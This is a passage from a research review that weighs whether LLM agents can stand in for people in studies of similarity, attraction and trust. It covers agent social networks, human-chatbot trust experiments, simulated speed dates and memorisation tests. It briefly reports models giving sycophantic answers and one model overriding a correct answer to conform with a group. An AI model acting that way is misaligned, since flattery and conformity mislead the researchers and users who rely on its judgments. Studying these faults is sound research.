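Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each agent and compared agents u and v by cosine similarity:

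similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors. For example, if each agent has only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Two agents whose lists point in the same direction score 1.

Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community (a cluster of agents that follow each other) as to random agents outside it. Because these agents might have grown alike after they connected, Hashemi and Macy also measured similarity at the time of following. On average, agents were then 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to accounts they did not. The paper describes this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the figure compares average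 similarity, not likelihood.

Opportunity could explain part of this, as it does among human friends. An agent that searches for posts about cats will mostly find agents that write about cats, and may follow some of them without turning down anyone else. The comparison group probably includes thousands of accounts that the agent never saw. A record of the accounts each agent saw and chose not to follow would allow a much better test.

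Connected agents also grew more alike, with their similarity rising about sixfold over a year. Similarity rose even among agents whose creators had given them no description. Hashemi and Macy interpret the rise as evidence of social influence. But the platform changed its underlying models around July 2023, and posts across the site became easier to identify as AI-written over time. If all agents were starting to write alike, connected ones would too, so the increase should be compared with the change among unconnected agents.

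### Choosing similar agents or becoming like them

In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) separated selection from influence more carefully, using about 20,000 English-language agents from the same platform. They had GPT-4o mini read everything an agent posted in a week and score the language from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine). As a check, they had it score 1,000 human Twitter users, and it identified their gender correctly 84% of the time. The agents' scores often fluctuated from week to week.

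For a numerical score like this, assortativity is the correlation between the follower's score and the followed agent's score. It was positive in all 52 weeks. When the researchers shuffled the links but kept each agent's follower and following counts, the correlation fell to about zero, so the pattern did not come from a few very popular agents.

To measure selection, Fadaei and colleagues estimated how the gap between two unlinked agents' scores affected the odds of a new link between them. In the first eight weeks, widening the gap by one standard deviation lowered the odds by 17.5%. In weeks 17 to 32, a wider gap slightly raised the odds, so agents had a weak tendency to follow others unlike themselves. The preference for similar agents returned towards the end of the year. The network as a whole could stay homophilous throughout because the data recorded no unfollowing, so old links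 remained.

To measure influence, the researchers tested whether an agent's score moved towards the average score of the accounts it followed. Agents can influence each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, so the researchers predicted the followed accounts' scores from accounts one step further away that the agent did not follow. Influence was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48. This method assumes that the more distant accounts affect the agent only through the ones it follows, which may not be true on a platform where agents can also read trending posts.

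Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar accounts and later adapted to them, a pattern some studies have also found in people. But the score may partly reflect what the agents post about. GPT-4o mini's explanations mention adventure and competition as masculine, and feelings and personal experiences as feminine. Agents that follow others for their posts about extreme sports would then seem to choose them for their masculine language. The selection model also did not account for shared connections, so some of the apparent preference could come from agents finding each other through accounts they both followed.

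Neither Chirper study measured basic values. Two agents could write about similar topics or use similar gendered language while holding opposing values. For example, an agent that prioritizes power and one that prioritizes universalism could both write about football. Following another agent is also very different from trusting it. An agent gives up nothing and risks nothing by following another, and may do so only to argue.

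### Moltbook

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports negative degree assortativity on Moltbook, another social platform for AI agents. This means that agents with many connections mostly interact with agents that have few. This pattern does not show whether agents that interact have similar values.

Agents on Moltbook would have had little chance to learn each other's values from the site's early conversations. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) studied 6,159 agents during the site's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. About a third of all messages were exact copies of viral templates. Researchers would have to remove these duplicates before applying Chirper's measure of similarity to the posts, because two agents would look alike just for having copied the same template.

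## Simulated judgments compared with human judgments

Conversations between agents can't show whether people would react the same way. To find out, some researchers have replaced one of the agents with a person, and others have asked people and models to judge the same profiles or the same dates. Models mostly agree with people about who is likeable, but they exaggerate the differences and are poor at predicting whether two particular people will like each other.

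### Talking with a model that shares an opinion

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults each discuss a topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The five topics included space exploration and higher taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Before the chat, participants gave their own opinion and filled in a personality questionnaire. Afterward, they rated three statements about trust, such as "I can trust the chatbot", on a five-point scale.

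The table shows the trust that the published regression predicts for people with moderate opinions, one point from neutral on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Model argues for | Model argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Participant moderately in favour | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Participant moderately against | 3.08 | 3.67 |

Pairs that shared an opinion averaged 3.66 and pairs that disagreed averaged 3.13, a difference of about half a point. Neither side of the argument received more trust overall, so the gap can't come from one version of the model being more appealing to everyone.

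The standardised coefficient for shared opinion was 0.218, meaning that trust rises by 0.218 of a standard deviation when the match between a participant's opinion and the model's rises by one standard deviation. Shared opinion accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. In human studies, the correlation between similarity and liking after a short interaction is almost the same, at 0.21. The agreement is probably partly coincidence, since one figure concerns a single opinion and trust in a machine, and the other covers many kinds of similarity between people. Still, both suggest that researchers should expect a modest effect from human raters.

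The effect was modest even though the model's opinion was easy to identify. A separate GPT-5 judge identified the assigned opinion in all 50 simulated conversations checked. Byrne's participants also knew the stranger's opinions, but they read a whole list of them and had no other information about the stranger.

People may trust the agreeing model more partly because it makes the conversation more pleasant, not only because it shares their opinion. In one published example, the agreeing model keeps answering "Exactly!" and "Absolutely!", while in another the disagreeing model raises one objection after another. Researchers could test this by having the model state its opinion on one topic and then discuss something neutral.

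Participants also rated models that agreed with them as more persuasive, yet changed their opinions more after talking with models that disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually effective when they argue against someone. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A person whose first score was too favourable by chance will tend to score lower the second time. This looks like persuasion if the model argued against the proposal and like resistance if it argued in favour. A group that discussed an unrelated topic between the two questionnaires would show how much scores change without any argument about the proposal.

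### Half a point and two points

In the English Osaka dialogues, the trust gap between identical and opposing values was 2.00 points after discussions of hobbies and 2.45 after discussions of housing. The agent and human gaps measure different things, so the roughly fourfold difference between them doesn't show that agents exaggerate the human effect, even though both studies used five-point scales.

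One difference is that the Osaka agents held extreme values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, while most of the British participants had fairly mild opinions. For people at the ends of the opinion scale, the same regression predicts a gap of about 1.1 points. Only 3% of participants were at the ends, so this figure depends on the relationship staying linear there.

The raters also had different things to judge. An Osaka agent had little character beyond its single value, while a person who disagrees with a chatbot about space exploration may still find it clever and well informed. The British participants knew they were rating a machine, and one of their three items was about its reliability.

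Converting the gaps to standard deviations doesn't solve the problem, because people's ratings and agents' ratings vary for different reasons.

A fair comparison would change only the rater. Researchers could give agents the opinions and personalities of the 1,000 participants, have them talk with the same versions of GPT-5, and ask them the same questions. If these agents showed a gap much larger than half a point, the difference would come from the raters.

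### Matching values in a hostage rescue

The Osaka group studied something closer to values than to opinions. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, varied how closely an agent's values matched a person's, before chatbots could hold this kind of conversation. They used a version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire to rank ten values for each of 89 participants. They then gave each participant five agents with scripted advice. The first agent promoted the participant's top two values, the second the next two, and so on.

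Each agent advised the participant on how to enter a building and save a hostage. For example, an agent promoting security and self-direction recommended following protocol and handing the kidnapper to the police, but left the choice of equipment to the participant.

The matching failed, and participants rated the second and third agents as more similar to themselves than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues found that, for participants who felt closer to the second agent than the first, the first had often promoted self-direction or universalism and the second stimulation or security. Security matters more in a hostage rescue, whatever a person's general priorities are. This fits the idea from risk management research that the problem at hand determines which values count. The researchers also suspect that participants read different values into the advice than its writers had intended.

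Perceived similarity correlated with trust (rank correlation 0.46), and a linear fit explained 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose to take in the agent they had ranked highest on value similarity and trust. However, participants rated similarity and trust one after the other, so a good impression of an agent could have raised both ratings. The analysis also pooled more than 400 ratings, although each participant gave about five, and ratings from the same person are not independent.

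Perceived similarity also mattered more than actual similarity among the speed-daters. The failed matching suggests that, in agent simulations, an agent's partner may notice a different value from the one in the agent's persona prompt. A conversation about choosing a home poses a problem that makes one value, probably security, more relevant than others, while a conversation about hobbies has no obvious problem of this kind.

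### Matching a person's personality

Personality had a much weaker effect than opinion in the British experiment. The standardised coefficient for shared personality was −0.069, a slight effect in the opposite direction to the similarity-attraction principle. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model about equally, but trust in the introverted model rose by about 0.19 points with each point of the participant's own extroversion on a five-point scale.

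Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it harder to keep a conversation going with a partner who was also quiet. People did take slightly fewer turns with the introverted model, 5.7 on average compared with 6.3. But the number of turns did not depend on whether the personalities matched, which gives this explanation little support.

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, reached a more favourable conclusion about similarity. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants chatted with two versions of a model, then rated each version from −2 to 2 on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation". The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for affiliation, or felt connection. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers asked them to consider whether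 they would get along with it if it were a real person.

In the first experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to write like either an anxious person or a calm one. Participants rated the calm version higher overall (an average of 0.61, compared with −0.20 for the anxious version). More anxious participants tended to feel closer to the anxious version (rank correlation 0.30), but anxiety made no clear difference to how people rated the calm one. Shared anxiety therefore made people less inclined to reject the anxious version.

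The second experiment compared extroverted and introverted versions. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted model than introverts did, and both groups rated the introverted model about the same. In the British study, by contrast, the two groups disagreed only about the introverted model. Introverts did not rate an introverted model higher than extroverts did in either study, so neither found that introverts are drawn to models with personalities like their own.

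In the third experiment, the researchers measured each person's five broad personality traits and built two versions of GPT-4.1, one with the same profile and one with the opposite profile. People felt 0.57 standard deviations closer to the version with the same profile, and 64% preferred it.

This result is weaker evidence of a preference for similarity than it looks. The opposite of an agreeable, calm participant is a disagreeable, anxious partner, so almost anyone might prefer the mirror. The mirrored models sent more positive messages and fewer negative ones. Agreeable participants also had the strongest preference for their mirror, as we would expect if people generally liked agreeable partners. A better control would give each participant the mirror of a different person who was equally agreeable.

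The affiliation score also partly measures perceived similarity. Two of its six statements were about whether the AI was similar to or different from the participant, so a participant who noticed the resemblance would get a higher score without liking the AI any more.

### People and models rating the same profiles

In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (August 2026), Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues directly compared ratings by language models and humans. They wrote profiles of fictional people, varying ten characteristics, including warmth, entitlement and how the person handles conflict. The profiles were meant to be socially attractive, mixed or unattractive. Raters answered five questions about each person's likeability and potential as a friend on a seven-point scale.

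In the first study, 34 models rated 12 student profiles three times each. Every model gave attractive profiles the highest average rating and unattractive ones the lowest. The models also largely agreed on the order of the 12 profiles, with a Kendall's W of 0.948, where 1 means identical rankings. But their average ratings across all profiles ranged from 3.87 to 5.09.

The comparison with people was smaller, using 14 of the models, 198 people and six profiles rewritten to describe employees of an AI startup. Each profile had a male and a female version, and changing the gender made no significant difference to the ratings from models or people. The table gives the ratings for one set of versions, with standard deviations in brackets.

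| Profiles | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 (1.02) | 6.23 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 4.31 (1.31) | 4.18 (0.76) |
| Unattractive | 2.79 (1.23) | 2.22 (0.55) |

People and models put the three groups in the same order, and their average ratings of the six profiles correlated at 0.98. The main difference was that people ranked Theo, a character with limited warmth who is not always available, higher than the models did.

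The gap between attractive and unattractive profiles was 2.78 points for people and 4.01 for models, or 44% larger. For the other set of versions, the models' gap was about a third larger than people's. The models also differed less from each other than the people did, so in standard deviations the gap in the table is about 2.5 for people and more than 8 for models. Reporting only the standardised gap would therefore make the models' exaggeration look far worse than it is in points.

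Averaging may explain part of the difference. If some people find a sarcastic colleague funny and others find them cruel, the average rating is near the middle, even if nobody gave a middling answer. If models all answer like one typical reader, their ratings would not cancel out in this way. The human ratings varied a lot, and only a little over half of the variation in individual answers came from the profiles.

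The correlation of 0.98 is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the researchers chose profiles that ranged from clearly pleasant to clearly unpleasant. A rater who can tell these apart will get most of the order right. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the first drafts of the profiles, and the finished versions may contain plainer cues than a real introduction would. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

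The researchers in this study did not compare the profiles with any assigned or measured personality of the raters. The result is therefore about general appeal, which is the partner effect in the formula for the Osaka ratings. It doesn't show whether a power-seeking model would rate a power-seeking profile the way a power-seeking person would.

Trust judgments resemble human ones less closely. BFHU's *Do you feel ‘judged’ by AI?* (2026) describes research by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University on how five models form trust in people. The overall pattern resembled human trust, but the models differed from each other, and in some cases a person's trustworthiness only weakly predicted how much a model trusted them. Dover warns that "we shouldn't assume they see people the way we do".

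Models don't always exaggerate in both directions, either. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* covers nearly 1,000 judgments of whether a statement was honest, and reports that people judged statements honest 59% to 64% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 67% to 99% for models. These older models, including GPT-4, leaned toward trusting everyone, which would shrink the gap between trusted and distrusted partners. Whether a model exaggerates or reduces human differences seems to depend on the task.

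### Simulated dates and real matches

A stricter test is whether a simulated conversation can predict what happened between two real people. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) ran this test on records of 8,378 four-minute speed dates among 552 people, held between 2002 and 2004. The records include each person's background, interests, self-ratings and preferences, and show whether both people wanted to meet again.

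The researchers first used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to turn each person's data into a character description of 300 to 500 words. A second model, Mistral-Nemo, then played both people on a date. Each character wrote private thoughts and a public reply, and its partner saw only the reply. Finally, a model acting as an observer read the two descriptions and the conversation and scored the couple's compatibility from 0 to 10.

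They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). To calculate it, compare the score of every couple that matched with the score of every couple that did not:

AUC = (comparisons in which the matched couple scored higher + half the ties) / all comparisons

Suppose two matched couples score 8 and 5, and three unmatched couples score 7, 4 and 3. The couple with 8 scores higher than all three unmatched couples, and the couple with 5 scores higher than two of them. That is five of six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect AUC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

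| Method, using information from before the date | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.61 |
| Observer of the simulated date | 0.60 |
| Observer combined with the two characters' own ratings | 0.57 |
| Similarity of the two profiles | 0.54 |

The observer's AUC was 0.60, which means that, given one couple that matched and one that did not, the observer would pick the matched couple 60% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that simulates no conversation, did about as well. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, matched couples scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher on average than unmatched ones.

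Shang and colleagues say that their methods beat the simpler ones, which is true only on their other measure, F1. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found. The observer scored 0.67, barely above logistic regression at 0.66. F1 can also be misleading, because predicting a match for every couple would score 0.67 on a test set where half of the couples matched.

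Profile similarity was barely better than guessing as a predictor, which is consistent with earlier research on human speed dates. The profiles covered interests and self-ratings but not basic values, so this result does not show whether shared values would have predicted more.

The observer can't provide independent support for the similarity-attraction principle, because the researchers told it to use the principle. Its prompt listed similarity-attraction theory first among three theories, and shared interests and values first among the things to consider. Since similarity alone reached only 0.54, much of the observer's modest accuracy probably came from something else, such as signs in the descriptions that a person was attractive or fun.

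The observer read the character descriptions as well as the conversation, so the simulated date may have contributed nothing. Having the observer score the same couples from the descriptions alone would show whether the date helped. Adding the characters' own ratings, the closest equivalent to what the Osaka agents reported, to the observer's score lowered the AUC to 0.57.

Shang and colleagues also offer a proof that such predictions improve as simulated people become more realistic. It bounds the error in a predicted compatibility score:

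|R̂ − R*| ≤ Aε + Bδ

Here R̂ is the predicted score, R* is the true score, and A and B are constants. The term ε is the largest difference between how likely the simulated person and the real person are to do something, and δ is an upper bound on how unpredictable people are at decisive moments. The error approaches zero as ε and δ both approach zero.

However, the proof treats R* as the score that the observer's ratings would give the real conversation, so it shows that judging a perfect simulation is as good as judging the real date. It does not show that the observer judges real dates correctly, or that language models are approaching a perfect simulation.

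Their second dataset, survey answers from 170 married or divorced couples on matters such as trust and conflict, does little to fill the gap. The observer reached an AUC of 0.92, but logistic regression on the answers reached 1.00. Because the answers alone separated the two groups almost perfectly, a simulation could add little.

Models may judge attraction better in real conversations. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, used data from 964 speed dates and found that ChatGPT and Claude 3 could detect attraction in brief first conversations. Two people who like each other may ask more questions or share a joke, but a simulated date contains only the signs of attraction that a model predicts they would show.

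### Typical reactions and particular pairs

The profile ratings and the dating predictions test different parts of a rating. Averaging almost 200 people's opinions of a profile cancels out most of what is particular to one rater. This leaves the partner effect, which a model can predict from general knowledge of what people like. Predicting a match also requires knowing how one particular person will react to another.

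*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* separately predicts real speed-daters' general selectivity (the rater effect), their general popularity (the partner effect) and the desire specific to each pair. Shang and colleagues' AUC combines all three. A score of 0.60 could come entirely from recognising popular people, even if the simulation contained no information about who suits whom. Subtracting each dater's general popularity and selectivity before testing the predictions would show whether any accuracy remained.

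A similarity effect belongs to the part specific to each pair, where the human comparisons offer the least support for simulations. To test it, researchers could show the Osaka transcripts to people whose values they had measured, and to agents with the same value profiles. Both groups would rate the same speakers. The researchers could then fit a line:

human rating = a + b × agent rating

If b is below 1, the agents exaggerate. The gaps in the profile study correspond to a b of about 0.7. If the same figure applied to the Osaka ratings, the English trust gaps of 2.00 and 2.45 points would shrink to about 1.4 and 1.7. These are still around three times the half-point gap among the British participants, so a general tendency to use more of the scale would not explain the whole difference. The extreme persona prompts probably explain much of the rest. Researchers could check this by giving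 the agents the same realistic profiles as the human raters.

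## When a simulation can stand in for a human study

Nobody seems to have run the Osaka experiment with people, so there are no human ratings to compare with the agents' ratings. The case for treating its results as predictions about people therefore rests on other experiments that compared models with human participants. In those experiments, models reproduced many published findings but also produced effects where people showed none. Similarity and attraction are harder to simulate credibly than most topics, because psychology textbooks describe the expected result and models trained on those textbooks may simply repeat it.

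### How often models reproduce published experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 published experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects (the effects of one factor on its own), but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found a wider gap in research on media effects, with 76% of main effects reproduced but only 27% of interactions. That 27% is six of only 22 interactions.

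Much of what psychologists want to know about similarity is an interaction, such as whether conversation weakens the main effect that people like those who agree with them. Models are less reliable on interactions than on main effects.

A high success rate is also weaker evidence if models find effects where people showed none. When the original studies had found no significant effect, Cui and colleagues' models still produced one 68% to 83% of the time, about as often as when the studies had found one. Cui and colleagues point out that simulated answers contain less noise, so the models may have picked up some real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. This seems unlikely to explain most of the extra effects.

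Published findings are also an imperfect benchmark for simulations. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project that repeated studies with people in fields from economics to sociology. A model whose results match three quarters of the published record probably matches some findings that new studies with people would not reproduce.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, reduced this problem by scoring only hypotheses that later human research supports. They rebuilt 12 studies containing 45 such hypotheses and ran them on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each statistical test, they estimated how likely it was that the effect was positive, negative or absent, first from the human results and then from the agents' results.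 They combined the two as follows:

agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

The h terms are the three probabilities based on people, and the a terms are those based on agents. Suppose the human results make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, while the agents' results make them 10% and 90% likely. Agreement is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. Average agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the model and the persona.

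When people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Performance also varied by subject. When given a simple instruction to act as a human participant, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.62 on social psychology but 0.26 on strategic games, which included an investment game about trust. None of the 12 studies was about similarity and attraction.

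Larger models may do better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used nine laboratory experiments from operations management. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced three of them, and the 72-billion-parameter model reproduced seven. None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026.

### What the usual exaggeration would do to similarity

Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects were two to three times as large as human ones. They measured size with Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation r:

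z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

After a short interaction between people, similarity and attraction correlate at 0.21 (Fisher's z = 0.213). If the effect were two to three times as large on the z scale, the correlation would be 0.40 to 0.56, and similarity would account for 16% to 32% of the variation in ratings, compared with 4% among people.

In the English Osaka dialogues, similarity level accounted for 18% to 32% of the variation in trust and closeness. A model that exaggerated the human effect by the usual amount would produce similar results. The match may be a coincidence, since the Osaka agents' values were so extreme that even an accurate simulation might show a larger effect than ordinary people do. Little or no exaggeration is needed to explain the Japanese figures of 4% to 8%.

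Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano overstated some effects and understated others, so dividing every simulated effect by two or three would not be a safe correction. In one study, students rated how comfortable they and their peers were with campus drinking habits. The gap between the two ratings was 1.71 points among people but typically only 0.63 among agents. Without human data on similarity, a researcher cannot know whether a simulation will overstate or understate its effect.

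### The case for simulated participants

The best evidence for simulation comes from forecasts of experimental results. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. Its accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, so it wasn't just recalling results.

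In a commentary on the later version of this work in *Nature*, Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size. The correlation could still be high because doubling every prediction doesn't change it. A researcher could therefore use the model to choose the more promising of two interventions without knowing how well either would work. Combined model and human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

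Another approach gives agents much more information about the people they represent. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built an agent from each interview. The agents predicted people's answers to questions from a large American social survey 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions the second time, an agent that matches 68% of their original answers scores 68 / 80 = 85%.

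Agents like these would suit research on similarity better than agents with one value, because each would have several priorities and a researcher could later introduce the real people they represent to each other and compare the results. But predicting someone's survey answers is easier than predicting whom they will like. A person's views on many issues follow from their background and other opinions, while their reaction to a stranger depends partly on what the stranger does.

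Anthis and colleagues are optimistic about simulation, but according to an article from Stanford (2025), Anthis acknowledges that models often give biased, sycophantic or insufficiently varied answers and generalise poorly to new settings. Anthis thought that another year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in. More than a year later, some of the same faults remain. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", agents modelled on particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

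### Too little variety

Hullman and colleagues cite six studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. Low variation inflates standardised effects and can distort comparisons between groups. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers seem nearly universal.

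Both errors can arise if a model gives every member of a group that group's typical answer. Suppose religious people rate the importance of tradition at 4.5 on average and secular people rate it at 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen secular person will value tradition more than a randomly chosen religious person about 24% of the time. If a model instead gives the groups averages of 5 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a secular agent will almost never value tradition more than a religious one.

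If simulated members of one group are more alike than real members, and simulated members of opposing groups are further apart, then matched and mismatched pairs of agents would differ more in similarity than the same pairs of people. This would inflate a similarity effect even if agents reacted to similarity exactly as people do.

Hullman and colleagues also describe evidence of caricature. When models answered as members of a demographic group, their answers tended to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what its members say about themselves. Models were also less consistent when a persona combined traits that don't usually go together, such as political conservatism and an open attitude to immigration. Friendships across political or religious lines often involve people with such combinations of views.

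Simulated conversations can also lack variety in style, even when their content varies. Atif and colleagues found that this often happened when their agents discussed public issues. If all agents sound alike, an agent has one less way to notice that its partner is different.

Topics such as race and gender are particularly hard to simulate. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' tests, the rate of reproducing main effects fell from 77% to 42% for studies on socially sensitive topics. Developers train models to avoid discriminating, so an agent playing a person who prefers their own ethnicity may not show that preference. Simulations of similarity in race or religion therefore need more checking than those of similarity in musical taste.

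Results also depend on wording. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that one model scored low on extraversion in one test and high in another, and that results on value surveys fell from 90% to 70% under prompts designed to mislead. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends varying prompts and comparing several models. The Osaka group tried eight persona designs on the questionnaire but used only the best one in the dialogues. Repeating some dialogues with the second-best design would show how much the trust gap depends on wording.

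### A finding that is already in the textbooks

A model may have learned the similarity-attraction principle both from textbooks and from ordinary writing about friends who have things in common. A simulation is supposed to draw on what people have written about their lives, so learning from the ordinary writing is fine. Learning from textbooks is a problem if it leads the model to give the published result regardless of what happens in the conversation. A simulation that agrees with the principle for this reason provides no new evidence for it and will repeat any mistakes in the literature.

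Hewitt and colleagues addressed memorisation by including unpublished studies, but nobody can do that for a principle as old as similarity-attraction. Checks for memorisation are also rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, and only one of those studies compared the two groups' answers on new scenarios.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for memorisation by changing the content of famous experiments. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches another line, after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. Bose gave models the original task and an invented version in which they matched strings of symbols. In some runs, Bose told the models that the task was a replication of the Asch experiment, and in others presented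 it as routine. Bose also gave some agents a warm, cooperative persona concerned with group harmony.

The table gives the percentage of critical trials in which each model followed the group.

| Model | Original task, not named | Original task, named | Invented task, named | Original, named, agreeable persona | Invented, named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 39.2 | 96.7 | 85.8 |
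| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

No model followed the group on the original task without the experiment's name. When the name was included, gpt-oss-120B followed the group more than twice as often as people do, sometimes writing down the correct answer and then overriding it. The larger Llama model followed the group only if it also had the agreeable persona, and then almost only on the original task. We would expect this pattern from a model reproducing a familiar experiment, but the Llama models also made more mistakes on the invented task when working alone, which makes the two tasks harder to compare.

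A model's familiarity with an effect does not always lead it to reproduce that effect. People are reluctant to abandon a project after spending money on it, even when its prospects are poor. gpt-oss-120B showed almost none of this well-known "sunk cost" effect, whether or not the prompt named it.

Framing gave a third pattern. People tend to choose a certain outcome when a problem describes gains and a gamble when it describes losses. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option, so its framing effect was only 0.02, compared with about 0.50 in people. Liu and colleagues' agents also often chose the certain option under both wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B's effect rose to 0.62 on the original problem and 0.79 on an invented one. The model can't have answered the invented problem by recalling the original numbers,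 but it may have learned how framing experiments generally turn out, and inventing new content doesn't remove that knowledge.

Bose tested conformity on three models but the other effects only on gpt-oss-120B, and used a single scenario for each version of the framing problem. The results show that memorisation and cues can produce a humanlike effect, but not how often they do.

A more specific test for similarity would compare agents that only read a partner's value profile with agents that talk to the partner. A model that applies the textbook principle that similarity attracts should show a strong effect in both cases, while one that behaves like people should show a much weaker effect after a conversation. The test isn't perfect, because a model could also have learned about the weaker effect from the literature, though far fewer texts mention it.

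### Prompts that give away the hypothesis

Psychologists call cues that suggest to participants what the researcher expects "demand characteristics". They usually try to hide a study's purpose because people may behave as they think they should. The Osaka prompts did not mention similarity, so they are closer to the conditions in which Bose did not name the experiment.

Naming a single extreme value still gives the agent a strong clue, because whether the partner shares that value is one of the few things it could base its trust rating on. A person would also consider the partner's humour, manners and resemblance to an old friend.

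An agent given only one value may rely on it almost entirely, whereas people would rely on it only partly. Bose's results on anchoring show a similar difference. When people estimate an unfamiliar quantity, an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand pulls their estimate toward it by about 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no influence and 1 is complete influence. For gpt-oss-120B, the influence was 0 for facts the model knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, so it essentially repeated the number. Bose says this may be a sensible response when a prompt contains no other information.

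A persona can also overwhelm the factor a study is meant to test. In another of Bose's experiments, a peer asked the agent for a costly favour, sometimes after doing the agent a favour first. Agents with the agreeable persona always complied and disagreeable ones almost never did, whether or not the peer had helped them. The Osaka personas did not have this effect, since the same agents gave very different ratings to different partners.

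Several changes to the Osaka design would test for cues:

- Give each agent priorities for all ten values, so that no single value stands out.
- Tell some agents that the study is about whether similar people get along, others that it is about whether opposites attract, and the rest nothing. If the ratings follow the description, the agents are responding to the hypothesis.
- Ask the agents afterwards what they think the study was about, as psychologists often ask people.

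The last check is the weakest, because a model's explanation of its own answer often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Bose suggests giving models an incorrect label for an experiment, much like the "opposites attract" version here, but has not yet run that test.

### Four uses of a simulation

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what the simulation is for. Piloting, which means looking for problems in a design before people take part, needs the least. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading simulated participants' reasoning to check whether different demographic groups interpret a question as intended. A researcher can spot an ambiguous question this way without trusting the simulated answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* advises against using models as participants but accepts pilot testing. A pilot of the hobby talks might show that agents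 rarely mention anything related to their values. A few people should try the materials too, because they might get bored during ten turns about hobbies and an agent won't.

Researchers can also use simulations to generate hypotheses and then test the promising ones on people. Because the human study validates the results, the simulations only have to be better than chance at identifying true hypotheses. But statistical significance in a simulation is a poor way to identify them. Suppose 10 out of 100 hypotheses are true, and simulations give significant results for 77% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones, similar to the rates in Cui and colleagues' tests. About 75 hypotheses will pass, but only about 8 of those will be true, hardly more than the original 10%.

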